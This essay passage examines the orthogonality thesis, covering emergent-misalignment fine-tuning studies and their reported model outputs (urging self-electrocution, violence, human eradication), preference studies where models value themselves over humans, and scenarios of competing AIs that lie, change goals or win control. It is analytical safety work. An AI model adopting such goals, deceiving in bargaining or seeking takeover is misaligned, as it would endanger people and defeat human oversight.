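Changing the rewards changes which behaviour the algorithm reinforces, but the trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward itself. Suppose a factory robot gets a reward for each paperclip it puts in a bin, and every bin in the training factory is red. A robot that wants paperclips in bins, one that wants paperclips in red containers, and one that wants the reward counter to go up would behave alike in training and earn the same reward. Their behaviour would differ only once the factory used bins of another colour or the robot could change the counter directly.

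Dung suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal if attributing a goal to a system only means describing a pattern in its behaviour. But in the red-bin factory, the same behaviour fits three patterns. To choose between them, we have to know what the robot would do in other factories, and the reward function doesn't determine that. Dung is cautious about extending his argument to systems that learn in other ways. He notes that the philosopher Patrick Butlin has claimed that systems that learn only by imitating examples can't have goals.

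So a developer who can reward anything may still be unable to give an AI the particular goal they want. That doesn't make strange goals any less possible. A robot that ends up obsessed with red containers is as good an example of orthogonality as one that wants paperclips.

Some designs restrict goals more severely. AIXI-tl, for example, can have goals only about its sensory input. Christiano worries that this limit might apply well beyond that design. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky asked whether he was imagining that superintelligences could optimise only something like internal reinforcement, and nothing outside themselves. Christiano replied that this was roughly one of the failures he had in mind. He wrote that optimising sensory signals might be a core feature of some useful algorithms, and that redirecting this optimisation towards the outside world might take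 a constant fraction of an agent's resources.

Losing a constant fraction of its computers is worse for an agent than losing a fixed number, because the loss doesn't become negligible as the agent grows. If the fraction were 10%, an agent with 1,000 computers would lose the use of 100, and one with a million would lose 100,000. That would fail Yudkowsky's test, which requires a paperclip maximiser to be 95% as efficient as its rivals, while a fraction of 3% would pass. Either way, the loss would affect agents with any goal about the outside world, including human welfare. The advantage would go to agents that cared only about their own signals, which is not what people who expect intelligence to bring morality have in mind.

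### Rewards that teach too little

Dung adds in a footnote that rewards also must not be too sparse. Suppose winning a game takes 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options, and a program gets a reward only when it wins. If it starts by choosing at random, it will win about once in 4^20 games, or once in 1.1 trillion, so it will have almost nothing to learn from. If the programmer rewards every correct choice, the program needs only about 80 guesses to find them all.

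A program may finish a long game such as Minecraft more often if it is trained with rewards for exploring and collecting resources than if it is rewarded only for finishing. The program also learns to explore even when exploring doesn't help. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't work equally well for all goals, because some rewards fail to produce a capable agent.

This counts against the strong form of the thesis only if the handicap is permanent. An agent that can plan can work out that exploring will help it win, so it doesn't need a separate reward for exploring. The difficulty is greatest at the start, before the agent can plan, so it is mainly a problem for the dynamic reading.

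If training tends to produce agents that value many things, those values might amount to a kind of morality. One could argue that an agent with any goal must rank things by how much they help and decide which risks are justified. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, would have to decide whether to risk the ones it has on a plan that might produce many more. It would constantly judge what is valuable and what is justified, even if it never questioned its final goal. An agent with many competing goals would have to make more of these judgements, and might hesitate before doing anything drastic.

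But the judgements in this argument are instrumental. A paperclip maximiser that refuses to gamble its stock is protecting its paperclips, and it may not take the same care with people. The argument also allows the final goal to stay fixed, so it weakens the thesis only if the intermediate values interfere with that goal.

We can't rely on having many goals to slow an agent down either. If weighing *G* goals took 2^*G* steps, an agent with 1,000 goals would need about 10^301 steps per decision, which no computer could perform. But the agent could score each plan on all 1,000 goals and add up the scores, which takes about 1,000 steps per plan. It might not find the best plan this way, but it could find one good enough to be dangerous, and none of its goals has to concern human welfare.

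### Two predictions about learned systems

Railton hypothesizes that moral learning and general learning have a common root. His hypothesis is about what happens by default when a system learns, and as Dung notes, he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But if responding to what matters ethically includes being moved by it, the hypothesis predicts that training which makes a system callous will also make it noticeably worse at other things.

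In *Orthogonality is Expensive*, Beren Millidge argues that full generality takes too many resources. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that somebody can build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that one AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. His argument applies only to orthogonality at runtime. An AI could have this if its world model, planner and reward function were separate parts, so that replacing the reward function redirected the whole system.

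But planning can take a lot of computation. A planner that looks ten moves ahead, with four options at each move, has more than a million (4^10) sequences to consider for every decision. Engineers can avoid this by training a policy, which goes directly from a situation to an action. A policy takes much less computation to run, but it has the goal it was trained on built into it and may be useless for a new one. Some systems don't even learn facts about the world that were irrelevant to the reward they trained on.

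Several readers objected to the name, because the orthogonality thesis is about design. Millidge agreed and suggested "well factoredness" as a replacement. Another reader inferred that a system that has learned to chat should be easy to steer towards friendly conversation and hard to steer towards seeking power, while the reverse should be true of one that has learned to win long strategic games. On this view, training makes some goals easier to steer a system towards than others, but which goals are easier depends on the training, and they needn't be good.

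On both views, changing a trained system's values will affect something else about it. Railton's view implies that the change should damage the system's abilities, while Millidge's implies that if the system's parts are poorly separated, it may be hard to change one aspect of it without changing others.

### Does ability survive a change in values?

Researchers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning, in which developers train it further on a small set of examples. In work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and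 advocated the eradication of humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment can occur without fine-tuning on computer code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 questions outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

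Betley and colleagues also checked the model's abilities. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge that scores on certain standard tests fell only a little, but complain that few studies check a wide range of abilities. Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so a harmful answer may reflect incompetence or lost safety training rather than new values.

Domingues and colleagues designed a larger experiment to deal with this. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on each of thirteen datasets, which included insecure code, incorrect mathematics and bad legal advice. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. They left out questions about the training topic, so a model that had learned to give bad legal advice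 couldn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For twelve of the datasets, they also fine-tuned a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

They measured each change as a share of the worsening that was still possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The ability tests covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Two other AI models also judged whether each answer was coherent. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

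| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in ability scores | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

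Three models behaved considerably worse while scoring slightly higher on the ability tests, and Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two points. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must lose much of its general ability if it loses its decent behaviour. The result for Ministral-3-14B is less clear because it had both the largest shift in behaviour and the largest loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues accept that part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

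The fall in coherence is a more serious complication. A quarter fewer of Qwen3-8B's answers were coherent after fine-tuning, so some of its abilities were impaired, whatever its test scores. Still, the size of a model's loss of coherence wasn't closely related to the size of its shift in behaviour. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence, but its behaviour shifted less than half as much as Ministral's.

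Railton could also reply that the experiment starts too late, because all eight models had acquired their abilities and learned to behave acceptably before anyone tried to corrupt them. Perhaps a system needs some responsiveness to ethics to become generally intelligent but can lose it afterwards. Testing that would require training a model to the same level of ability without ever rewarding or demonstrating decent behaviour. The fine-tuning results support the weak form on its static reading, at the levels of ability these models have, but they provide much less evidence about how a callous system could become capable.

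### Do values change one at a time?

If goals could vary freely in trained models, it should be possible to make a model reckless about money without changing the rest of its behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do this. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would make it behave better elsewhere while learning the advice just as well. None made a meaningful difference. In most of their other experiments too, the better a model learned the narrow task, the more broadly misaligned it became.

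Zhang and colleagues tested one model on one dataset and varied only the schedule, so another method might succeed. But they also cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution, behaving badly in every area, is more stable than the narrow one and easier for a model to reach.

Some of the extra difficulty comes from the goal itself, because "give reckless advice about money and good advice about everything else" is a more complicated instruction than "give reckless advice". Under the strong form, an agent needs no machinery beyond what its intelligence and its goal require, which allows for a more complicated goal being harder to learn. This result is therefore weaker evidence against the strong form than it looks. There would be strong evidence against it if a bad goal and a good goal of equal complexity differed greatly in how easily the same model could learn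 them.

The bundles aren't fixed, either. In the experiment by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception but by no more than 0.066 on any of the other seven behaviours. Training on insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment, produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most studies use, but it also produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which those questions didn't detect.

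Domingues and colleagues then compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The overall rate still accounted for about 60% of the variation in the models' profiles. Bad behaviours therefore tend to rise together, but one can rise much more than the others, and which one does depends on the model and the data.

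Nobody has established why they rise together. One explanation is that models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious one. A person who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is more likely than most to be callous about other things, so a model that has learned this pattern would also act callously in other areas. Other explanations are that models infer a harmful intention from the examples, or that the effect comes from the training process itself. If the first explanation is right, the bundles reflect correlations among the people whose writing the model learned from, and a system that learned from something else might have different bundles or none.

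Correlations between values are evidence against the idea that a developer can adjust a model's goals one at a time. They matter less to the orthogonality thesis, because a model can have a set of bad values as readily as a set of good ones. In the experiments, a small amount of training moved capable models from one set towards the other.

### How much of this concerns final goals?

A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it pursues for its own sake. It may recommend violence because it is playing a villain or has lost its safety training, and the AI judging its answers may be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training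 on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.52% of the time after training on material such as scatological jokes. A misalignment rate of around 5% may therefore mean only that the training data were unusual. Rates near 30% are harder to explain this way, although the studies used different models and questions.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how lasting the change is by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the change, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid reversal largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

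They conclude that emergent misalignment is a brittle, superficial effect. If the length of the training answers can determine whether a model seems to have changed its values, the model may have learned a way of answering rather than a new goal. An agent with a final goal in Bostrom's sense would pursue it in many settings and by many means, whether its answers were long or short.

This weakens the case against orthogonality at least as much as the case for it. If these models have no final goals, their misbehaviour doesn't show that an intelligent system can have bad ones, and their usual good behaviour doesn't show that intelligence leads to good ones.

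### Do more capable models come to want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to a goal by asking whether a model's preferences fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, varying the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and chose these numbers so that the formula

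P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the size of a difference into a probability. If two outcomes have values of 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. For the largest, these appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from a model that chose at random but stuck to each choice. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. These results support Taylor's claim that more intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences.

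The values of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. This is the finding that most resembles the convergence thesis, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data. Part of the trend might also come from more capable models giving less noisy answers. If two models had identical underlying values, but random noise made up half of the variation in each model's measured values, the correlation between them would be only 0.5. If noise made up a tenth of the variation, the correlation would be 0.9. To separate the effect of intelligence from these other causes, researchers would need equally capable models that had learned from very different material.

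The models also weren't converging on anything that most people would recognise as morality. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But more capable models were generally more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power, with some exceptions. Their attitude to non-coercive power didn't change with scale.

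Greater capability doesn't reliably protect a model's good behaviour, either. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily fine-tuning misaligned it. The two newest models were the hardest to misalign, but the near-perfect result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to a network instead of the whole network. In this model, the additions left an important pathway untouched in 48 of 64 layers.

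Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked large reversals lower than smaller models did, as the argument for goal preservation predicts. However, the models were answering hypothetical questions, not resisting a real change.

The researchers were able to change a model's values deliberately by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on United States census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that hadn't been part of the training. Developers could therefore still change the values that the models shared, whatever had made those values similar.

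## Do evolution and competition favour some goals over others?

Selection does not always produce agents that want what it selects for. Natural selection produced intelligent animals, and its only standard was how many copies of itself a gene led to. Yet people do not want above all to have as many descendants as possible. They use contraception, enter monasteries, study abstract mathematics and worry about fictional characters.

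This mismatch arose because selection favoured animals that wanted food, sex, safety and company for their own sake, since these usually led to offspring. Hunger makes a mouse eat, whereas wanting grandchildren wouldn't, because a mouse can't work out that eating today will lead to grandchildren next year. People inherited such wants and keep them even when acting on them no longer leads to offspring.

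In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Anthony Berglas argues instead that every agent has one "super goal", to exist in a competitive world, and that all its other goals serve this one. Readers offered suicide, celibacy and self-sacrifice for strangers as counterexamples. He answered that such behaviour is rare. But a claim about every agent is false if there is even one exception. A reader also pointed out that survival could mean living on through one's children, earning eternal life in heaven through celibacy, or having a bunker full of guns and food. If all of these count as survival, knowing that people have that goal barely helps us predict what they will do.

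Berglas also confuses an effect that selection favours with a goal that somebody has. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, the gene can spread without anyone wanting it to, even though each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the anaemia.

Humans are limited evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Some people devote their lives to curing diseases and others of similar intelligence to planning massacres, so intelligence alone doesn't determine what a human wants. But all humans have similar brains, and none of them is much like a paperclip maximiser. Evolution is more informative about how goals arise, because selecting for success at one thing can produce minds that want many other things.

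The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that human goals have also changed in a particular direction. People still want food and sex, but an urge to explore the next valley grew into an effort to map radiation from the early universe, and a wish for status led to rockets and category theory. The essay concludes that goals become more general as intelligence increases, so an AI would be unlikely to keep a small, rigid goal. Humans do show that a clever mind can attach an old drive to new objects, but those objects include chess, theology and conquest, and few of the cleverest people care mainly about becoming cleverer.

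### Must every intelligence be full of values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that knowledge and values evolved together, so nobody can separate an animal's intelligence from what matters to it. He borrows the term "vicarious selectors" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Heylighen thinks perception works similarly, because vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores everything else.

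That is a convincing description of animals, but it doesn't conflict with the thesis. Values can be built into every part of a mind and still be terrible. To refute the thesis, Heylighen would have to show that every intelligent mind needs particular values, including minds that didn't evolve.

Heylighen extends his argument to all minds using the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without first examining everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so there are 30^60 (about 4 × 10^88) ways a game of 60 turns could go. The real world offers far more possibilities. He concludes that an agent with a single overriding goal, and no other values to narrow its search, could never decide what to do. He thinks language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which next steps are plausible, and human writing mostly reflects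 ordinary morality. He therefore would not expect a model asked for a better paperclip factory to propose people as raw material.

Chess is a counterexample to the general claim. Programs play it far better than any human without examining 4 × 10^88 games. They estimate which positions tend to lead to a win, and winning is the only standard for those estimates. An AI could likewise learn which facts tend to matter for making paperclips. The frame problem shows that a mind needs shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts must include concern for people.

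Heylighen's account of evolution even suggests how to make a mind with very different values. Selection by a single standard, reproduction, produced a hierarchy of tastes, fears and interests. Breeders who selected machines by how many paperclips they made would produce a different hierarchy. The machines might want wire, factories and electricity for their own sake rather than paperclips, much as people want food and sex. The breeders would then have failed to instil the goal they chose, but the machines' goals would still be alien to us.

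Heylighen expects today's AI systems to lack any drive to compete, because people select them for being useful. He worries more that they will be too eager to please. But people can select only for behaviour they observe, and the same behaviour may fit several different goals, as with the robot and the red bins. The selection pressure would also change if AI systems began competing with one another for computers and energy instead of for customers.

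### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts what it calls logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. It rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary narrow goals would remain plausible after realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay argues that agents do better in a complicated environment if pursuing their goals directly involves becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and improving their picture of the world. It doesn't predict that the winners will be kind to humans.

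The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land. Omohundro and Bostrom treat survival, resources and greater ability as means that would help an agent achieve nearly any final goal. Land thinks selection leads agents to want these things for their own sake. He thinks everything tends towards the goal of greater intelligence, because intelligence improves all other means. He therefore argues that goals converge, but not that they converge on moral ones.

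The essay's main reason is that keeping a narrow goal is a burden. A paperclip maximiser must preserve its concept of a paperclip through every revolution in physics, refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that don't have these burdens. If competition is ruthless, even a small burden might be enough to eliminate it.

But the rival goals have a similar problem. "Intelligence" is no easier to translate into a new physics than "paperclip". An agent that wants more intelligence must decide what counts as more, and one that wants only to survive must decide what counts as itself. Berglas raises this second problem when he asks whether an AI that rewrites its own mind has improved itself or has died and left a successor. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have to answer that question as long as the successor makes paperclips.

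Berglas describes how selection might remove an AI's goal. Suppose several superintelligences make paperclips, and a random error causes one to lose that goal and care only about existing. It no longer uses resources to make paperclips, so it grows faster and eventually displaces the others. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the slightest disturbance will eventually knock it over and it will never right itself.

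Readers of his post pointed out that this process needs copying, variation and time. If one AI in a million had lost its goal, and this gave it a 1% advantage in each generation, its descendants would need about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. The other AIs would have a reason to stop them long before that. One reader added that a paperclip maximiser would guard against changes in its goal and destroy competitors while they were still weak, because both lead to more paperclips.

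Competition doesn't always favour intelligence, either. A reader of the 2026 essay pointed to the enormous success of ants and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might defeat a few very clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but bacteria have repeatedly evolved resistance to antibiotics.

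### Can a narrow goal use the same means?

Arbital answers a simpler version of the selection argument, in which a paperclip maximiser without curiosity would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind a more curious agent. Anyone who makes this argument has noticed that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, and a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would notice it too.

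The same reply works for growth. Suppose a factory can either make a batch of paperclips or build another factory each year, and three agents start with 1,000 factories each. The first wants only to grow, so it always builds. After 20 years it has about a billion factories (1,000 × 2^20). The second wants paperclips and is impatient, so it uses half its factories each year to make them. It ends with about 3.3 million factories (1,000 × 1.5^20) and has made about 3.3 million batches. The third also wants paperclips but is patient, so it builds for 20 years and has as many factories as the first. In the following year it can make about a billion batches, over 300 times what the impatient agent made in 20 years.

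Selection in this example works against impatience, not against the goal of making paperclips. An impatient agent that wanted to feed the hungry would also fall behind. In the discussion of Berglas's post, one reader argued that a contest between a paperclip maximiser and an AI that wants power would depend on how much each discounts the future. If the factories in the example last indefinitely, building one more is worthwhile for any agent that values a paperclip next year at more than half a paperclip now.

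The patient agent does have a problem if the competition never ends. It can never stop building without falling behind, so it never makes a paperclip, and its goal makes no difference to anybody. Losing the goal would then give the agent little competitive advantage and keeping it would give none, so only the agent's own precautions would prevent random errors from slowly eroding the goal. The 2026 essay is right that a goal won't necessarily last through long competition just because an agent uses its intelligence as a means to that goal. But whether the goal lasts depends on those precautions, which an agent can take for the sake of any goal.

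### Changing a goal to win trust

Competition can also give an agent a reason to change its own goal. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think cover most such cases. The agent expects the change to produce better results by its *old* goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal, since they can't respond to a change they don't know about.

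Their simplest example is a game in two steps. Alice plays either Nice or Mean, and an AI then decides whether to give her the reward it promised for playing Nice. Suppose the AI gains 1,000 paperclips if she plays Nice and loses 300 if it gives her the reward. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. She foresees this and plays Mean, so the AI gets nothing.

Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 500 paperclips. If Alice plays Nice, the AI would lose only 300 paperclips by paying, so it pays. Alice foresees this and plays Nice. The AI ends up with 700 paperclips instead of none. A similar change could make its threats credible.

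If Alice and the AI met often, the AI might give her the reward just to keep its reputation. Miller and colleagues think reputation works less well for agents that can rewrite themselves, since an AI that has cheated can change its goal and win back people's trust. But the AI could also get Alice to trust it without changing its goal, for example by leaving the reward with somebody she trusts.

Bargaining can also favour being able to lie. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will say when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If the AI is known to be able to lie, the attacker learns nothing from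 what it says and always raids the fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 points in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed. It then loses 50 points on average if it can't lie, but only 10 if it is known to be able to lie.

How much these pressures change an agent's goal depends on its surroundings. An AI far more powerful than any other agent around it needn't care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. An AI with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes to its goal. Their third environment is intense competition, in which many AIs with the same technology need the same scarce resources, none can survive being slightly less competitive than its peers, and they fail to agree on limits.

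In that environment, let *p* be the share of an AI's goal that concerns influencing other agents, for instance by being loyal to allies. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is for its original goal, such as making paperclips. Other AIs would prefer an ally with a *p* of 0.51 to one with 0.50, so the AI at 0.50 must raise its *p* to 0.52. Its rival must then respond, and so on until *p* is close to 1. Miller and colleagues conclude that the survivors might have almost the same goal.

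The result depends on an assumption in their model, that AIs can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other their goals. If they could use deposits or enforceable contracts instead, the pressure on their goals would be weaker. Even intense competition may also preserve more than one goal, as Miller and colleagues show with aggressive and passive AIs. Suppose two aggressive AIs lose 1 each when they meet, two passive ones gain 1 each, and an aggressive AI gains 3 from a passive one, which gains nothing. If a share *a* of the population is aggressive, the average results are

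aggressive: 3(1 − *a*) − *a* = 3 − 4*a*

passive: 1 − *a*

These are equal when *a* is two-thirds. If more AIs become aggressive, the passive ones do better, so the population returns to the same mixture.

An agent that changes its goal repeatedly can end up with one very different from its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by agreeing to value both things equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although each change was rational given the goal it had at the time.

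It could have protected itself at the first change by adding a rule never to accept another change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. With that rule, the weight it puts on paperclips might shrink but would probably never reach zero.

Miller and colleagues count these cases against the orthogonality thesis because a more intelligent AI will understand bargaining better, so its goal will come to depend on its intelligence. But by their own account, an AI with no rivals would keep its goal, while an equally intelligent AI with the same goal and many rivals would give up almost all of it. The cases therefore count against the dynamic reading in some environments, but they don't support the idea that intelligence alone makes goals converge. They also offer humans little reassurance, since an AI that changes its goal to please powerful neighbours has no reason to accommodate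 people who can neither help nor harm it.

### When does a small handicap matter?

If a certain final goal makes an agent less efficient, we can estimate how much this matters using Christiano's toy race, in which the more productive of two projects wins. His factor of two for luck means that the logarithm of a project's productivity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ln 2, so its productivity falls between half and double its typical value about two-thirds of the time.

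The difference between two independent projects then has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. If one of them has a handicap *h*, its chance of winning is

Φ(ln(1 − *h*) ÷ 0.98),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 5% handicap, ln 0.95 is about −0.051, which gives Christiano's figure of about 48%. For a 50% handicap, the chance falls to about 24%. A project that has to work at half its rival's efficiency can therefore still win almost a quarter of the time.

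Yudkowsky's test allows a handicap of up to 5%, while Christiano's stricter standard requires the handicap to shrink towards zero. For Christiano, the handicapped project was an AI with human values, and he called a 5% loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic".

The table extends his model to a race with many competitors and to long races, in which luck averages out. In the long races, each project's luck is independent in every round, and the project with the higher average logarithm of productivity wins.

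| Race | No handicap | 5% handicap | 50% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, one round | 50% | 48% | 24% |
| 99 rivals, one round | 1% | 0.83% | 0.05% |
| One rival, 100 rounds | 50% | 30% | less than one in a trillion |
| One rival, 1,000 rounds | 50% | 5% | effectively zero |

The amount of luck also matters. If luck changed productivity by only about 1%, instead of by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap would win a single-round race about once in 7,500 tries. A goal that slightly handicaps a project therefore hardly matters in a short, chaotic race, but it makes losing almost certain in a long or predictable one.

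The model also assumes that somebody knows the size of the handicap. Christiano worried that people could easily argue that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. A project would still win a single race about 1% of the time at 10%, but would have no realistic chance at 0.0001%. This was his practical reason for preferring the stricter standard, unless it proves impossible to meet.

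### Possible goals and likely goals

Selection can't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, because the defeat of every paperclip maximiser wouldn't show that such agents are impossible. The Arbital article contrasts the thesis with the claim that any AI, however people build it, will end up pursuing only its own survival as a final end. To establish that claim, a critic would have to show that no design could prevent this change in goals, even in an agent with no competitors.

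The strong form is more vulnerable, because it denies that pursuing a goal involves any difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. But competition only magnifies differences in efficiency that already exist. If wanting paperclips makes an agent 5% less efficient, it would do so even without competitors, and that alone would be a problem for the strong form. The critic must therefore look for the inefficiency by studying how minds work. One possible source is the work of translating a goal into new concepts, but selection arguments haven't shown that this takes more work for paperclips than for intelligence or survival.

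Selection does count heavily against forecasts that treat all goals as equally likely. If many AIs copy themselves, vary and compete for a long time, we should expect the survivors to be patient, protect themselves and seek influence. In a comment under the Arbital article, Christiano lists ways the thesis might fail, the first being that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence may have "a fundamental advantage". Such an advantage would make these systems more likely to control resources in the distant future, and would make it less likely that the agents in control care about human welfare.

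The forecast is much weaker if one AI wins early. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the real crux, since an AI with a narrow goal might need to win only once and could then prevent further competition. The essay answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats. That gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but it could do so while keeping a narrow goal, such as making paperclips.

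Berglas expects competition to return inside the winner, because any part that started to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. He points out that a better theorem prover will replace an older one. But the winner can choose its theorem provers by how much they help it make paperclips, as farmers choose cows by how much milk they give. Competition among its parts would threaten its goal only if some part could spread without being useful to the winner, and the winner failed to stop it.

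## Which version of the thesis survives?

Armstrong offers two replacements for the literal thesis. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. For agents that people could build, he falls back on a weaker thesis with the same exclusions, claiming only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible final goals. He thinks the weaker thesis keeps nearly all the practical implications of the strong one.

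Cooper points out that "extremely little constraint" is ambiguous. It could mean that very few pairings of high intelligence with a goal are impossible, or that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any goal. The first can be true without the second, just as drivers on a motorway with no speed limit may go at any speed, yet most drive at similar speeds. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant the first but finds the second a more natural reading. Armstrong's arguments support only the first.

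Neither of Armstrong's versions requires a goal to be coherent, and neither covers an agent that learns that the things it cares about don't exist. The other counterexamples suggest a fuller version. A highly intelligent agent could have a final goal, and in at least some surroundings keep it, if:

1. the agent can feasibly represent the goal, directly or through a pointer;
2. the goal ranks outcomes coherently;
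3. the goal concerns the world and not the agent's own cognition; and
4. the agent can re-express the goal as it learns.

The surviving version includes the words "highly intelligent" because a roundworm can't want low inflation. In the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a commenter declares the thesis "stone-dead" because some goals don't fit into a world model that is too simple, but this refutes only the literal version. The words "in at least some surroundings" are there because of Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser and the AIs that bargain their goals away.

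### Four conditions on the goal

The thesis needs the condition about representation because no physical agent can store the arbitrary ranking over 300 features. Unlike Arbital's version, this condition doesn't exclude goals that an agent can store but can't achieve, such as setting a hash of the universe to zero.

The surviving thesis must require coherent goals, because an agent with circular preferences has no consistent ranking of outcomes to act on, and neither does an agent whose only goal is to fail at all its goals. This requirement excludes very little that people worry about, since a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible can be perfectly coherent.

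The thesis needs the condition about cognition because of the wish to be stupid. The condition refers to "cognition" rather than Armstrong's "intelligence" because of the wish to know no physics. Like Armstrong's exclusion, it rules out some harmless goals, but a thesis that covers slightly too few goals can still be true. The condition must not exclude goals that include the agent only as one mind among many, such as the welfare of all thinking beings.

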